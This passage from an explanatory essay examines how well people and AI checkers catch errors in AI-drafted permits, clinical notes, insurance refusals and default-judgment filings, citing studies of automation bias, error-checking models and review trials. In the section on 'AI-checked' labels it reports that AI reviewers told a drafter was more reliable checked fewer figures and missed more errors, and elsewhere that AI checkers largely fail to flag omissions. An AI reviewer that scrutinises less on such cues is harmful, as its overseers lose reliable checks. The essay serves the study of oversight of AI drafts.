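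The dice experiment can be checked against real courts, where some American judges receive a computed score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found that judges often override these scores, which have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. That is reassuring about giving an experienced judge a single number, but the judge still has to write the reasons, which an AI draft would also supply.

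### When research confirms the wrong answer

Giving the reviewer more time seems an obvious remedy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested it and got a discouraging result.

In their second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. They first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew the model was usually but not always right; it was right on 75% of the questions. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final probability.

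After doing the research, they were more confident in the model's answer than they had been after reading it, even on questions where it was wrong. The same was true of a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. The research had some value, since they moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones. But their final accuracy was 74%, about the same as if they had copied the model every time.

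Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence in the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the argument. The same could easily happen with the permit. A reviewer looks up the building's volume, the test pressure and the name of the test standard, and finds that the draft has all three right. None of these affects whether the limit is 40 or 60, but she now feels she has checked the section.

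Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, written by the same model to help them test its answer. The list did not help overall, and in the first wave of the study people who had it did slightly worse. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful. A comparison group of ten people saw no AI answer and used only web searches. They averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answer. Two others scored lower than almost everyone, so seeing the answer may mainly have made people's scores more alike.

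The first study had a more hopeful result. In it, 192 paid participants questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems, and half of them first saw the model's arguments for both answers. Seeing both arguments did not raise accuracy overall, but it helped on questions the model itself had answered wrongly. A reviewer who sees only the case for the draft's conclusion doesn't get that benefit.

The participants were mostly not experts in these subjects, and the models date from 2023. A nuclear engineer reviewing a containment section has knowledge that the model may lack. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results, and concluded that people had probably improved on the model largely by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to it on the rest. That suggests the reviewer's own knowledge matters more than her skill in questioning the draft.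 It also means she contributes less as models gain more of that knowledge.

### The cost of disagreeing

An AI draft can shift the burden of proof onto a reviewer who disagrees with it, which can weaken the review even when she knows the draft may be wrong. She can accept a claim by signing, but to reject it she has to find the source, work out the right value, trace where else the wrong one appears and write down her reasons, which the applicant or her own manager may then dispute. She has to do this work even if the applicant carries the burden of proof in law.

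Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured a very mild version of this burden. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value "according to the AI", and asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and planted errors in some of them. Half of the participants only had to mark a value as wrong, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

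People who had to type the right value rejected fewer of the AI's values and accepted more of the wrong ones. They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Requiring people to justify a correction evidently screens out some bad corrections. Whether that is worth missing more errors depends on the decision. In a permit, a needless correction leads to an argument with the applicant, while a missed one may do much more harm. The effect was small, but so was the extra effort, since the right number was usually in the table on the screen.

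The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of numbers that were in the table but broke the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. The participants were members of the public who had just read a short tutorial, and a specialist would do better. Still, Gordian's confusion of safety limits with operating ranges was this third kind of error, where the number is real and the reader has to understand what it means.

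Limited time makes the imbalance worse. Suppose a draft contains 60 factual claims, and checking each one against its source takes three minutes. A full check would take 180 minutes, but the reviewer has only 40, enough to check 13 claims. If one of the 60 is wrong and she picks her 13 at random, she has a 22% chance of finding it. If three are wrong, she has about a 53% chance of finding at least one and a below 1% chance of finding all three.

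A good reviewer checks the claims that matter most or look odd rather than picking at random, which helps as long as wrong claims look odd. But the calculation also assumes that finding an error takes no extra time. Suppose the fifth claim she checks is wrong, and she needs 20 minutes to work out the right value and write her reasons. She has then used 35 of her 40 minutes and can check only one more claim. She ends up checking six claims instead of 13, even though she now knows the draft is less reliable than it looked.

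Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of how long a sensible person would check a draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Correcting a found error costs R minutes. An error that nobody finds costs c minutes later on, to whoever has to deal with it. Checking is worthwhile only if the probability q that the draft contains an error is above a threshold:

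q† = κ / (c − R)

Above that threshold, the best checking time is V = κ ln(q/q†). In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each, and errors will remain in 0.85% of them. If she wrongly believes that only 1% contain an error, she will spend less than a minute on each, and errors will remain in about 8.5%. She saves roughly 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the later harm from the additional errors results in a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

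The formula also shows how a reviewer's incentive to check weakens when other people bear the consequences of mistakes. Suppose she takes into account only 60 of the 600 minutes, because the rest falls on the applicant or the public. The threshold rises to 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, so she has no reason to check a draft with a 10% chance of error. If she would lose more time by correcting an error than by leaving it, she is better off not finding it. The burden of proof therefore shifts even if she has no bias.

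Better drafters may not lead to better permits, at least at first. Above the threshold, a reviewer who knows the true error rate responds to a better drafter by checking less, so the reviewer saves time but the share of errors that get through stays the same. Lijo hasn't tested this on people, and real reviewers rarely know the error rate. The model also assumes that a draft has at most one important error, so its figures mainly indicate the direction of the effects.

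### What the draft leaves out

All the arithmetic so far concerns claims that are in the draft. If the permit should have required a second leak test after the first experiment and doesn't mention one, the reviewer could spend the full 180 minutes, confirm all 60 claims and still miss the problem. No line is wrong, so there's no line to check. (A gap in a document differs from Skitka's error of omission, which is a person's failure to notice something. A reviewer who overlooks a missing leak test because the software raised no alarm has made one, and the gap is in the draft.)

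Missing content is also hard to prove once someone suspects it. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, used panels of AI models to verify suspected errors. The panels confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of suspected inventions, but the rate for suspected omissions was no more than about a fifth of the rate for doses. Unlike a wrong dose, an omission depends on a judgement about what the note ought to contain. According to the study, the low rate may reflect the standard of proof more than the number of real omissions.

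The reviewer's burden of proof is heaviest when the draft leaves something out. She can challenge a wrong number by pointing to the right one, but to challenge an omission she has to argue that the topic belongs in a document that looks complete without it. She needs some idea of what the document should contain before she reads the draft, either from experience or from writing down what she expects. At Idaho, one model's section on the reactor building left out the emergency shutdown system. An engineer would notice that immediately, because every reactor has one, but might not notice if the second leak test were missing, because it is specific to this permit.

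### Does an "AI-checked" label lower scrutiny?

When a checker has passed the draft, the reviewer has one more reason to stop checking. Several studies come close to testing this, but no published experiment seems to have put an "AI-checked" label on some of a set of identical documents and measured how many errors people then found.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to verify AI-generated answers about a document. Some had only the document, some also had passages that a search tool had picked out, and some had an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made people faster, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and detect fewer of the wrong ones. The study suggests that people may be more accurate on harder questions if they are sent to the full document. An explanation is more persuasive than a bare label, so a label could have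 a smaller effect.

A checker that finds nothing is like the silent aid in Skitka's simulator, and the evidence about silent aids is more direct. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the same pattern for software that checks prescriptions. People missed errors when the software gave no alert, but correct alerts greatly reduced the number of errors.

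A pass from the checker may also change how sure people feel without changing what they look at. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists could revise their rating and their confidence after seeing the AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The study suggests this may be passive reassurance.

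Lijo tested how AI reviewers respond to a false statement about the drafter's reliability. The reviewers checked short briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When the instructions described the drafter as ten times more accurate than it was, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This matters for any agency that tells its AI reviewer how accurate the drafter is, but it is not evidence about human reviewers.

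Lower scrutiny doesn't necessarily make the final decision worse. Suppose, based on the eye-tracking figures, that readers alone would miss 29% of all cancers, and that readers with the AI would confirm every cancer it marks but miss 61% of those it doesn't. The AI could then overlook nearly half of all cancers before the two together missed more than the reader alone. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading work by 44%. A good checker can more than make up for a less attentive human if it catches enough of the drafter's errors.

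The label's wording may also matter. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which concerns university study materials, argues that a label naming the person who checked them can prompt readers to look harder, but it does not measure this effect. For the permit, "no problems found" gives the reviewer nothing to follow up. With a note that the checker matched 47 of the 60 claims to their sources and couldn't match the other 13, she would know to spend her 40 minutes on those 13.

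### Distrust, and when people check properly

Many people dislike text they know came from an AI, which ought to make them more careful with it. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 50.9% of software developers said they examine AI-written code more strictly than human-written code. They also described relying less on trust and the author's explanation, and more on concrete tests. But they may not review code the way they say they do. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine described a more careful procedure than the one they followed.

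Hazra and colleagues directly observed how researchers edited abstracts written by humans and by AI. When they told the researchers where each abstract came from, the difference in editing between human and AI text disappeared, mainly because the researchers made fewer changes to abstracts they knew a human had written. Knowing that an abstract came from an AI had only minor effects. Disclosing that a draft came from an AI may therefore increase reviewers' vigilance less than supporters of disclosure hope, although editing an abstract for style is a different task from looking for errors.

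In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that a person's general view of AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor early experience with the tool had a clear effect. People who saw three wrong values at the start were no more careful afterwards than people who saw three right ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that a run of good drafts makes reviewers less careful, because three values are a much shorter run than a year of good permits.

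People can also ignore good advice. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A reviewer who overrides a correct draft also makes a mistake, and measures that only make reviewers more suspicious will produce more of these mistakes.

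Much of the variation between studies seems to come from who takes part and what they have at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise say the effects vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

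That is encouraging for official decisions, since a reviewer of record is usually an expert doing her own job. But expertise doesn't always protect reviewers from an AI's errors, as the radiologists show, and neither does training. Sánchez describes 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and still reasoned less accurately when a model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

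Accountability is the factor an agency can most easily change. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch said that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Skitka's finding about students who handed responsibility to the aid fits that view. In Lijo's formula, accountability means that the reviewer bears more of the later cost c, which makes checking worthwhile at lower error rates. But a signature has this effect only if someone is likely to discover the error and trace it to her. A wrong leak limit may go unnoticed for years, while her manager sees the backlog of unsigned permits every Monday.

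## Do clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted notes, messages and coverage decisions?

Clinicians have been signing AI drafts since 2023, and researchers have so far studied how clinicians handle these drafts more closely than how nuclear regulators do. Most of the drafts are replies to patients or visit notes. These aren't determinations, but the clinician who signs one is responsible for it. An insurer's decision on whether to pay for treatment is a determination, though there is less evidence about how carefully insurers' doctors review those decisions.

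### Errors in replies to patients

Most American health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal. Epic, whose record system many hospitals use, offers a tool that drafts a reply from the patient's message and selected parts of the record. The clinician can edit the draft or write a new reply from scratch.

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening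 complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in AI drafts, and only one doctor caught all four. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the message but left the error in.

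The experiment was small and had no comparison group of doctors who answered the same messages without a draft. A busy doctor writing her own reply might also have missed the blood clot. The result therefore shows that doctors are poor at finding errors in drafts, but not that patients would be safer without the drafts.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared surgeons' answers written with and without AI drafts, and those written with drafts were rated better. Nine Indian eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and by telling the model what to change. Other surgeons in the group rated the answers without knowing how they were written. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of the edited ones and five of those revised by instruction. Answers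 written with AI help also scored higher on accuracy and completeness. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, compared with 335 for the edited drafts, so some of them probably lost marks for being too short.

When the surgeons could edit the drafts directly, they changed only 34 of the 144. They corrected plain mistakes, such as a statement that no needle goes into the eye. But one surgeon left in advice that patients wash their hair after a week, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". This is a small example of the shifted burden of proof, since he accepted advice he would not have written himself and did not think the difference was worth correcting.

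The timings help explain why. Surgeons took 52 seconds on average to write an answer themselves and 28 seconds to deal with a draft. When they edited the draft, they took 50 seconds, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged.

### Whose answer does the patient get?

If doctors change little in a draft, the signed reply will mostly contain the model's advice. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of this in *The effect of using a large language model*. Six cancer doctors answered simulated messages, first on their own and then by editing GPT-4's drafts. The content of the edited replies was closer to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. Sharma and colleagues found much the same with a newer model. The surgeons in their study noticed that the answers became more uniform, and some welcomed this.

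How much this matters depends on how far the draft is from what the clinician would have written. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) found that drafts from three small models, with no special adaptation, covered only about a quarter to a third of the content of an expert clinician's reply. Roughly nine-tenths of their text had no counterpart in the clinician's version. Some of this gap is harmless, because clinicians also differ from one another. But the models were particularly weak at asking patients for more information, and a missing question is as easy to overlook as the missing leak test in the permit.

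In real clinics, the main safeguard so far has been that clinicians ignore most drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in working clinics. Average use in the live pilots was no higher than 20%, and in one pilot clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff at the University of Colorado's health system used 12% of 21,323 drafts. A later review of 35 studies, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also describes low adoption and a nearly universal need for edits.

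The clinicians often had good reasons. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 201 drafts from a pilot at Ohio State University and found problems with the information in 44% of them. Two of the six clinicians in the pilot dropped out early. The other four all voted against adopting the tool, because reviewing and editing the drafts took more mental effort than they saved.

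Clinicians at a Dutch hospital used the drafts more often. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies and found that clinicians started from the draft in 58% of them, but deleted nearly all of its text in more than half of those cases. About a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part of the draft. In that quarter, the median word match between the draft and the final message was 86%, compared with 16% when the clinician started from a blank page. Clinicians may have kept the drafts that were already right, or they may have stopped looking for errors once they had decided to keep a draft. The study can't show which, because nobody checked the sent messages for errors. The clinicians also saved no time overall, since they spent longer reading before they began to reply.

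I don't expect low use of AI drafts to remain a safeguard. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought these drafts would need less editing. Both models are already old. As drafts get better, clinicians will use more of them and change less. A permit reviewer may not even have the option of starting from a blank page if the applicant wrote the draft.

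### AI scribes and the time they save

An AI scribe records and transcribes a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the visit note. The clinician then corrects and signs the note.

There is better evidence that scribes save time than that draft replies do. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American centres, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. In *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026), observers timed consultations and measured a saving of about 43 seconds each. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) reports a saving of about 73 seconds per patient in an emergency department. Scribes also seem to improve doctors' well-being, as both DAX and Nabla did in a randomised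 trial summarised in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*.

None of these figures separates the time spent writing from the time spent checking, and a doctor who signs without reading saves the most time. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) estimated, without timing anyone, that a scribe saved doctors at a Melbourne hospital about 41% of their documentation time. Its model explicitly assumes that the doctor reads the draft once at an ordinary adult's reading speed, which takes about 42 seconds for a typical draft of 168 words. The model allows no time for checking the draft against the transcript.

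### How often scribes make mistakes

In 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for two months. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked them to rate some of their own draft notes. *One note in three*, which used panels of AI models to verify suspected errors, covers three commercial scribes that each processed the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations. In a third audit, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had doctors annotate individual sentences.

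| Audit | Material and reviewers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes, rated by the doctors who had seen the patients | omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, an error with a risk of serious harm in 5.3% |
| *One note in three* | 565 notes, checked by AI models against transcripts | at least one verified failure in 31.3%, an omission in 15.4% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences, annotated by doctors | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |

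The rates depend heavily on what the reviewers count as an error. In *One note in three*, the share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard of proof. Some of the failures would be errors by any standard, though. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

Doctors' own notes also contain errors. *One note in three* cites a scribe vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* and found that every note differed materially from its transcript. But human notes may still be better overall. *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* describes a Veterans Health Administration study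 in which notes from 11 AI scribes were consistently lower in quality than those from 18 clinicians.

### What an edited note tells us

Hospitals can easily measure how much doctors change AI-drafted notes, because the software keeps both the draft and the final version. At Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited.

Doctors may have read the notes they left unedited. The Davis doctors had no concerns about 68% of the notes they rated, so a careful doctor could have left far more than 14.9% of the notes untouched. Heavy editing doesn't show that a doctor checked carefully, either. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 drafts, 20 of which contain an error. One reads every draft closely, corrects the 20 errors and changes nothing else. The other rewrites the opening sentence of all 100 drafts to suit her style and notices none of the errors. The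 second doctor has an edit rate of 100%, compared with 20% for the doctor who caught every error. The average share of words that individual doctors at Davis changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, but those figures don't show who was more careful.

The error rates from Davis have a related weakness. The doctors who rated the notes were the same people who would sign them, so their ratings probably missed the kinds of errors they tend to overlook. The 5.3% of notes with a serious error are only those in which a doctor noticed one when asked to look. Multiplying that figure by the two-thirds of errors that doctors missed in Biro's simulation would not give the rate of serious errors in signed notes.

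Edits are more informative when researchers look at their content. Akhlaghi and colleagues compared the transcript, the draft and the final note for 248 emergency patients. The doctors made 872 additions and only 271 deletions, and about 83% of the additions concerned something already in the transcript. The doctors were often restoring things the scribe had left out, which is evidence that clinicians repair omissions. To find out how many omissions remained, the researchers would have needed a full list of what each note should have contained.

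### Using a model to check the notes

An AI checker could compare every note with its transcript before the doctor signs, without getting tired. It can be good at judging the statements a note contains. *One note in three* cites a test in which a checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays.

Fox and colleagues found that checkers are much worse at catching omissions than additions or alterations. They built 500 pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and asked eight designs of checker to score both. The checkers gave the flawed note the lower score 79 to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50 to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%. When given only one note, as in a clinic, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably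 more often than complete ones.

Rewording the instructions and taking a vote among several checks did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the complete ones. This was a large improvement, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions. The checkers also had trouble when a finding was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note.

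This gap matters because omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in several human audits of the notes. People may not share the checkers' weakness. In a planted-error study by Biro's group, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A doctor could therefore help most by looking for what is missing and leaving the checker to verify what is there.

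These benchmark results do not show how well a checker would work on a hospital's own notes. When Fox and colleagues tried their methods on notes from the three commercial scribes, the settings that worked on the benchmark did not transfer to those notes. A hospital would have to calibrate a checker on its own notes before it could know how far to trust a note that passed.

### Coverage decisions

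A coverage decision resembles a permit more closely than a clinical note does. The insurer compares a file with written criteria, and in many cases a doctor who has never met the patient signs the refusal.

The best-known example predates language models. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna would pay for the procedure. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject such claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna objected that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for low-cost procedures, and that no one was denied care because it refused payment after treatment.

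Review time is better evidence here than an edit rate would be, because an unedited note may be correct or unread, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The figure does not show how many of the rejections were wrong. Most could have been right if Cigna's rules were sound and the diagnosis codes were accurate, but the doctor's signature would still have added nothing to their accuracy.

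Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has since started using AI in this kind of review. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) programme began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, including skin substitutes and some knee operations, before Medicare pays. Under WISeR's design, a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality.

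That payment changes the incentive to check. In Lijo's formula, a reviewer checks less when the consequences of a mistake fall on other people. A wrong refusal mostly harms the patient, and a company in WISeR may earn money from it. A wrong approval costs the company the share it would have earned. The company's clinicians would therefore probably examine a recommendation to approve more closely than a recommendation to refuse, unless the quality adjustment is strong enough to offset this incentive.

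Several states have passed laws meant to preserve human judgement in coverage decisions. Since 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any refusal on grounds of medical necessity and to consider the patient's individual circumstances. Arizona passed a law in 2025 requiring an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal personally and exercise independent medical judgement. Texas goes further and bars automated systems from making these refusals, even in part.

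If regulators enforce them, these laws would prevent another 1.2-second review for the decisions they cover. They do less to prevent errors by a doctor who opens the file, reads the AI's summary first and sincerely agrees with it. She has exercised her own judgement but may still miss an error, as radiologists did when they followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. An insurer could test for this by planting a few wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many of them its doctors reject.

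### How far the clinical evidence applies to permits

A permit reviewer has some advantages over these clinicians. She may have weeks to review a file, and she can consult specialists and put formal questions to the applicant. The doctors in Biro's simulation were doing inbox work, which people often fit in between patients. They missed two-thirds of the errors, but that figure is not an estimate of how many errors nuclear engineers would miss.

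But a clinician who signs a visit note was at the visit, so she can compare the draft with her own memory. That is probably how the Melbourne doctors knew what to put back. The permit reviewer did not design the building, so she can't spot a wrong leak limit from memory. She also has far more to check. The typical Melbourne draft was 168 words long, while the licensing chapter Gordian produced was 208 pages.

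Clinicians also find out about some of their mistakes quickly. A pharmacist may query a misspelled drug, and a child with ketoacidosis will get visibly worse. Other clinical errors stay hidden, such as a wrong diagnosis that is copied into later notes. Patients who are refused coverage know about it and can appeal, but few do. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, people appealed about 12% of private Medicare plans' refusals of advance approval in 2023, and the plans reversed about 82% of those. The appealed cases were probably stronger than the rest, so the other refusals were not necessarily wrong as often.

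An overly lenient permit produces even less feedback, because the applicant has no reason to complain and the neighbours don't know what the limit should be. To measure a reviewer's error rate, an agency would have to plant errors in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and count how many she finds, because it could not learn the rate from complaints or accidents.

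## Do courts and lawyers catch errors in AI-drafted legal documents?

Errors are more likely to come to light in court, because most cases have an opponent who reads every filing and order and benefits from finding mistakes. Opponents have exposed many of the AI errors that courts know about. But in millions of cases that American courts review each year, the person being sued never replied. The plaintiff can then ask for a default judgment, which is a ruling in their favour without a contest, and nobody outside the court checks the plaintiff's papers.

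### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Some of the best evidence that AI can improve official review comes from these uncontested cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) covers cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. Debt buyers, which purchase unpaid debts and sue to collect them, brought the cases. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases. Staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, and a court attorney has about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The files in the study averaged about 55 pages.

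Most of the requirements are factual. The complaint must give the balance when the lender wrote off the debt, the date of the last payment and the debtor's last known address. A sworn declaration must contain evidence for each. The papers must name every company that has bought the debt since the write-off. The creditor must also have sued within four years of the last payment.

The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. At least three law students independently checked each file using guidelines from legal academics and court staff, and the majority view decided each finding. In 4% of the cases, a major defect, such as a claim filed too late, should have prevented judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded a smaller sum because the figures were inconsistent, and in 32%, it should have required the creditor to correct errors before granting judgment.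 If the 4% held across 30,000 requests, the court would wrongly grant about 1,200 judgments a year.

Those errors come from ordinary human review under pressure, and most studies of AI drafts lack that baseline. Some of the gap between the court and the auditors must be due to the time they spent, since the auditors averaged 14 minutes per case.

The team then built a checker, the Default Assistant, which runs on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it retrieves a few pages of the file and picks out relevant quotes and tables. Ordinary software searches the original for each one and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the highlighted passages. The software check prevents the assistant from citing passages that don't exist, though it can still misread real ones.

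In the trial, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training that a court attorney had helped design. Everyone had the files and a checklist of the requirements, but only some students saw the tool's recommendations. Students had up to ten minutes per case, and the website marked any requirement they left unfinished as satisfied.

| Requirement | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Tool alone |
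| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when written off | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof of agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Sum requested matches complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement, with accuracy rising from about 88% to 94%, which eliminated nearly half of the errors. They were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

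Most of that improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students with the tool wrongly rejected roughly 75 sound items, compared with roughly 145 for students without it. The rates also imply that they caught 75 of the 89 defects in their cases, compared with 67 without the tool. Six of the eight additional catches concerned whether the sum requested matched the complaint. On the debtor's address, students with the tool caught 12 of 19 defects, one fewer than students without it.

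Fewer false alarms mainly benefit creditors with valid claims and the staff who deal with them, but a debtor whose creditor sued too late needs the reviewer to catch the defect. Of 11 cases with a defect that should have prevented judgment, students without the tool rejected eight and students with it rejected nine. That difference of one case is only weak evidence that the tool helps reviewers catch more of these defects.

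The balance could be different in the court. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although the audit found a disqualifying defect in six. Because staff almost never reject a case, they have few false alarms to eliminate but more missed defects to find. The students without the tool also had more than twice as much time as court attorneys, and a checklist that isn't part of the court's standard procedure. On the other hand, court staff often have months of experience, while the students were new to the work.

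Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should show whether staff still open the cited pages after months of mostly correct recommendations. A four-hour session is too short to show this.

### What happened when the tool was wrong

About 7% of the tool's recommendations in the trial were wrong, and the students caught most of them. Worledge and colleagues counted a case as over-reliance when a student accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that a student without the tool had judged correctly. They found a few such cases for each requirement. More often, a correct recommendation kept a student from making a mistake that a student without the tool had made.

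The primary care doctors in Biro's simulation did much worse than the students, but their task was very different. The students' only job was to check, and they answered narrow questions with the evidence one click away. Nothing in the drafts pointed the doctors to the sentence that mattered.

The checklist also helps reviewers catch omissions, as lists helped the AI checkers of medical notes. If a creditor leaves out the sworn declaration, the reviewer still has to answer a question about it. A permit agency could write a similar list of what every permit needs, but it would not include a second leak test that only this building requires.

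Students using the tool scored slightly higher than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements. The students and the tool may have made different mistakes and corrected each other, but the differences in score were not statistically significant.

The Default Assistant checked the creditors' filings, not its own drafts, so the trial does not test whether a model can find its own errors. Drafting and checking may not stay separate, however. Worledge and colleagues note that filings may continue to rise as debt buyers use AI to file more cases. A debt buyer could also use a model to check each filing against the court's published requirements and fix every mismatch it found before submitting it.

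The tool compares the complaint with evidence that the debt buyer attached, so fewer mismatches are good news only if the debt buyer's records are right. Suppose its database has the wrong date for the last payment, and both the model's complaint and the attached exhibits repeat that date. The tool will find that the two agree. The debtor may remember when she last paid, but she hasn't replied to the lawsuit to correct the date.

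### Two withdrawn orders

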